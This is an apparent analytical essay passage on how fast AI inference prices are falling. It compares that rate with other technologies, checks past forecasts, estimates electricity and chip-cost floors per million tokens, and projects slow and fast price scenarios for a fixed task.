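Zhu's hedonic index of AI prices fell 0.51 a year, more slowly than sequencing costs and only slightly faster than computing costs. The claim that AI is getting cheaper faster than any earlier technology therefore depends on tracking the lowest price of reaching a given score.

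The comparison also uses only about three years of detailed AI data, but decades of data for the other technologies. Every long record includes slow periods, and AI has had less time to go through one. Sequencing costs fell at an annual rate of about 6-fold in the first ten months of 2008, and using that rate would cut AI's lead from 4.2 times to 1.4. For scores that models reached two years earlier, AI's lead over sequencing is only two and a half times. The choice of computing data matters less. Using the Human Progress figures would lower AI's lead over computing from six times to four.

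A benchmark score is also a less uniform product than a genome or a kilowatt-hour. A kilowatt-hour runs the same machines whichever power station it comes from. One reader of Roodman and Bye adds that work in production also needs retries, checks and human approval, and expects their cost to fall much more slowly.

Another reader, Nils Lehr, argues that the curve would be much flatter if it included the losses that investors have covered. OpenAI spent $2.60 for each dollar of revenue in 2025. Even if AI prices covered all costs three years ago and would now have to be 2.6 times higher to do so, the annual fall would still be about 9-fold instead of 13-fold. If companies' losses were similar relative to revenue throughout, the correction would not change the rate. Losses make today's prices a poor guide to full costs, but they can't explain most of the decline.

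### Forecasts so far

Experts' price forecasts can stay wrong for a long time. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Few forecasts of AI prices have given both a rate and a date, so few can be checked for accuracy.

In November 2024, Appenzeller described costs falling tenfold a year, expected them to keep falling, and warned that the rate might slow. Two years later, the rate looks about right for scores that were new at the time but was probably too fast for old ones. GPT-3's performance cost 6 cents per million tokens when the post came out, and two more tenfold falls would take the price to 0.06 cents. On an H100 running at its theoretical top speed and costing $2 an hour, the arithmetic for a 3-billion-parameter model costs 0.33 cents per million tokens. Reaching 0.06 cents would take a much smaller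 model or much cheaper computation, and would leave the provider almost no margin.

Epoch AI cautioned in 2025 that the fastest price falls in its data, up to 900-fold a year, were recent and might not last. Its 2026 study supported that warning, finding a slower fall of 75-fold a year even for newly reached scores, though the two studies measure cost differently.

Ord expected in December 2025 that rising costs would cause practical use of agents to fall further behind their measured abilities. METR's records of individual runs have not supported this for software tasks.

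Epoch AI estimated in a February 2026 reply to Ord that the cost of a given ability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. So far, prices are falling faster than that. CatalystNeuro reported that one level of performance on Artificial Analysis' index became 56 times cheaper between February and August. It also considers what a 100-fold drop would change. At CatalystNeuro's average rate of 30-fold a year, a drop of that size would take 16 months.

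Gartner forecasts that providers' costs for a model of fixed size will fall by over 90% by 2030. Because the forecast holds model size fixed, it can come true even if the price of a fixed capability falls far more.

### The electricity and chip-cost floor

A provider that sells tokens for less than the cost of the electricity they use loses money on each one. SemiAnalysis' tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro allow a rough estimate of this minimum price. In those tests, a GB300 chip that costs $2.31 an hour to own and run processed 35.5 million tokens an hour, most of them input. The estimate also assumes that the chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 2 kilowatts and that electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

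| | Per chip-hour | Per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $0.16 | 0.45 cents |
| Chip and other costs | $2.15 | 6.05 cents |
| Total | $2.31 | 6.5 cents |

Each token takes about 0.2 joules. Electricity is 7% of the cost, so doubling its price would add 7% to the total. Even if the chips were free, the cost could fall only 14-fold, because the electricity would still cost money. Any larger fall requires less energy per token.

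Data centre construction costs suggest a similar share. Diamandis (2026), in *Everything in Tech Gets Faster. The Grid Doesn't*, puts the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at about $50 billion, including $35 billion for chips. Running it at full power for five years at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost $3.5 billion, or about 7% of the construction cost. Diamandis concludes that the supply of power limits the industry more than its price does. A shortage of grid connections can still keep token prices up by limiting the number of working chips.

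Prices at the cheap end of the market are already fairly close to DeepSeek V4 Pro's serving cost. With the same mix of eight input tokens to one output token, GPT-6 Luna's list prices average 14.4 cents per million tokens. If Luna costs as much to serve as DeepSeek V4 Pro, its price could fall only 2.2-fold before OpenAI lost money on each request. GPT-6.2 Astra averages $11.56 per million tokens on the same mix, 178 times DeepSeek's serving cost. Astra may cost far more to serve, but the wide gap leaves much more room for a cheaper model to replace it.

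### How much room is left

Some sources of savings can be used only once. Giving up an 85% margin would cut a price 6.7-fold. Removing 4,000 reasoning tokens from a 4,500-token answer would cut the output 9-fold, if they aren't needed. Moving from 4-bit to 2-bit numbers could at best double efficiency again, and Appenzeller was unsure in 2024 how much further this technique could go. Together, these savings would cut the price at most about 120-fold, which is less than two years of decline at 13-fold a year.

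A longer decline would have to come from better chips, serving software and smaller models. Chips improve by about 30% a year in performance per dollar, and at that rate costs take nearly nine years to fall tenfold. *MIT Technology Review*, as summarised by *Media Monitor*, reports that today's data centres are far from the physical limits, but that gains in computation per unit of energy are slowing. Koomey sees room for improvement in smaller switches and at higher levels such as software, though he thinks companies would have to change their organisation and business models to get it.

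Each new generation of chips gives engineers another round of tuning serving software, so these gains partly depend on how often one arrives.

Shrinking models has produced large savings, but the trend can't continue for long at its past rate. If the number of parameters needed for a given score kept halving every 3.5 months, a 1-billion-parameter model would match the scores of the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 in a little over three years. Such a model could store only a small fraction of the facts K3 does, and it might perform poorly as an agent.

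### Two scenarios

A task might cost $10 with the best model available today, and a buyer might want it done to the same standard in future.

In the slow scenario, margins stay the same and chips improve 1.3-fold a year. Smaller models, better software and shorter answers together contribute another 2-fold a year, less than the roughly 3-fold a year that Gundlach and colleagues estimated for the cheapest models. Multiplied together, these gains lower the price 2.6-fold a year.

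In the fast scenario, the task's price follows the pattern that Roodman and Bye found for newly reached scores. It initially falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, and the logarithm of that rate declines linearly until the rate reaches 4.7-fold a year after two years. The price therefore falls 37-fold in the first year, 9-fold in the second, and 4.7-fold in each later year.

| Years from now | Slow | Fast |
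|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| 1 | $3.85 | 27 cents |
| 2 | $1.48 | 2.9 cents |
| 3 | 57 cents | 0.6 cents |
| 5 | 8.4 cents | 0.03 cents |

Electricity costs limit how long the fast scenario can last. If serving costs 15% of today's price and electricity is 7% of the serving cost, the task uses about 10 cents' worth of power. The price in the fast scenario falls below 10 cents within two years, so the energy needed for the task would have to fall at least 17-fold in three years (2.6-fold a year) and 375-fold in five (3.3-fold a year). The energy efficiency of models running on local hardware rose about 1.76-fold a year from 2023 to 2025, excluding the effect of better chips. The fast scenario is therefore believable for a year or two, while margins and wasted tokens can still shrink, but much harder to sustain for five.

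Prices could fall even more slowly than in the slow scenario. Zhu's index fell only 1.7-fold a year, and scarce chips could hold prices up for a time. A firm that would automate the task at $1.50 would wait about two years in the slow scenario and only a few months in the fast one. A firm that needs the price to reach one cent would wait more than seven years in the slow scenario and less than three in the fast one.
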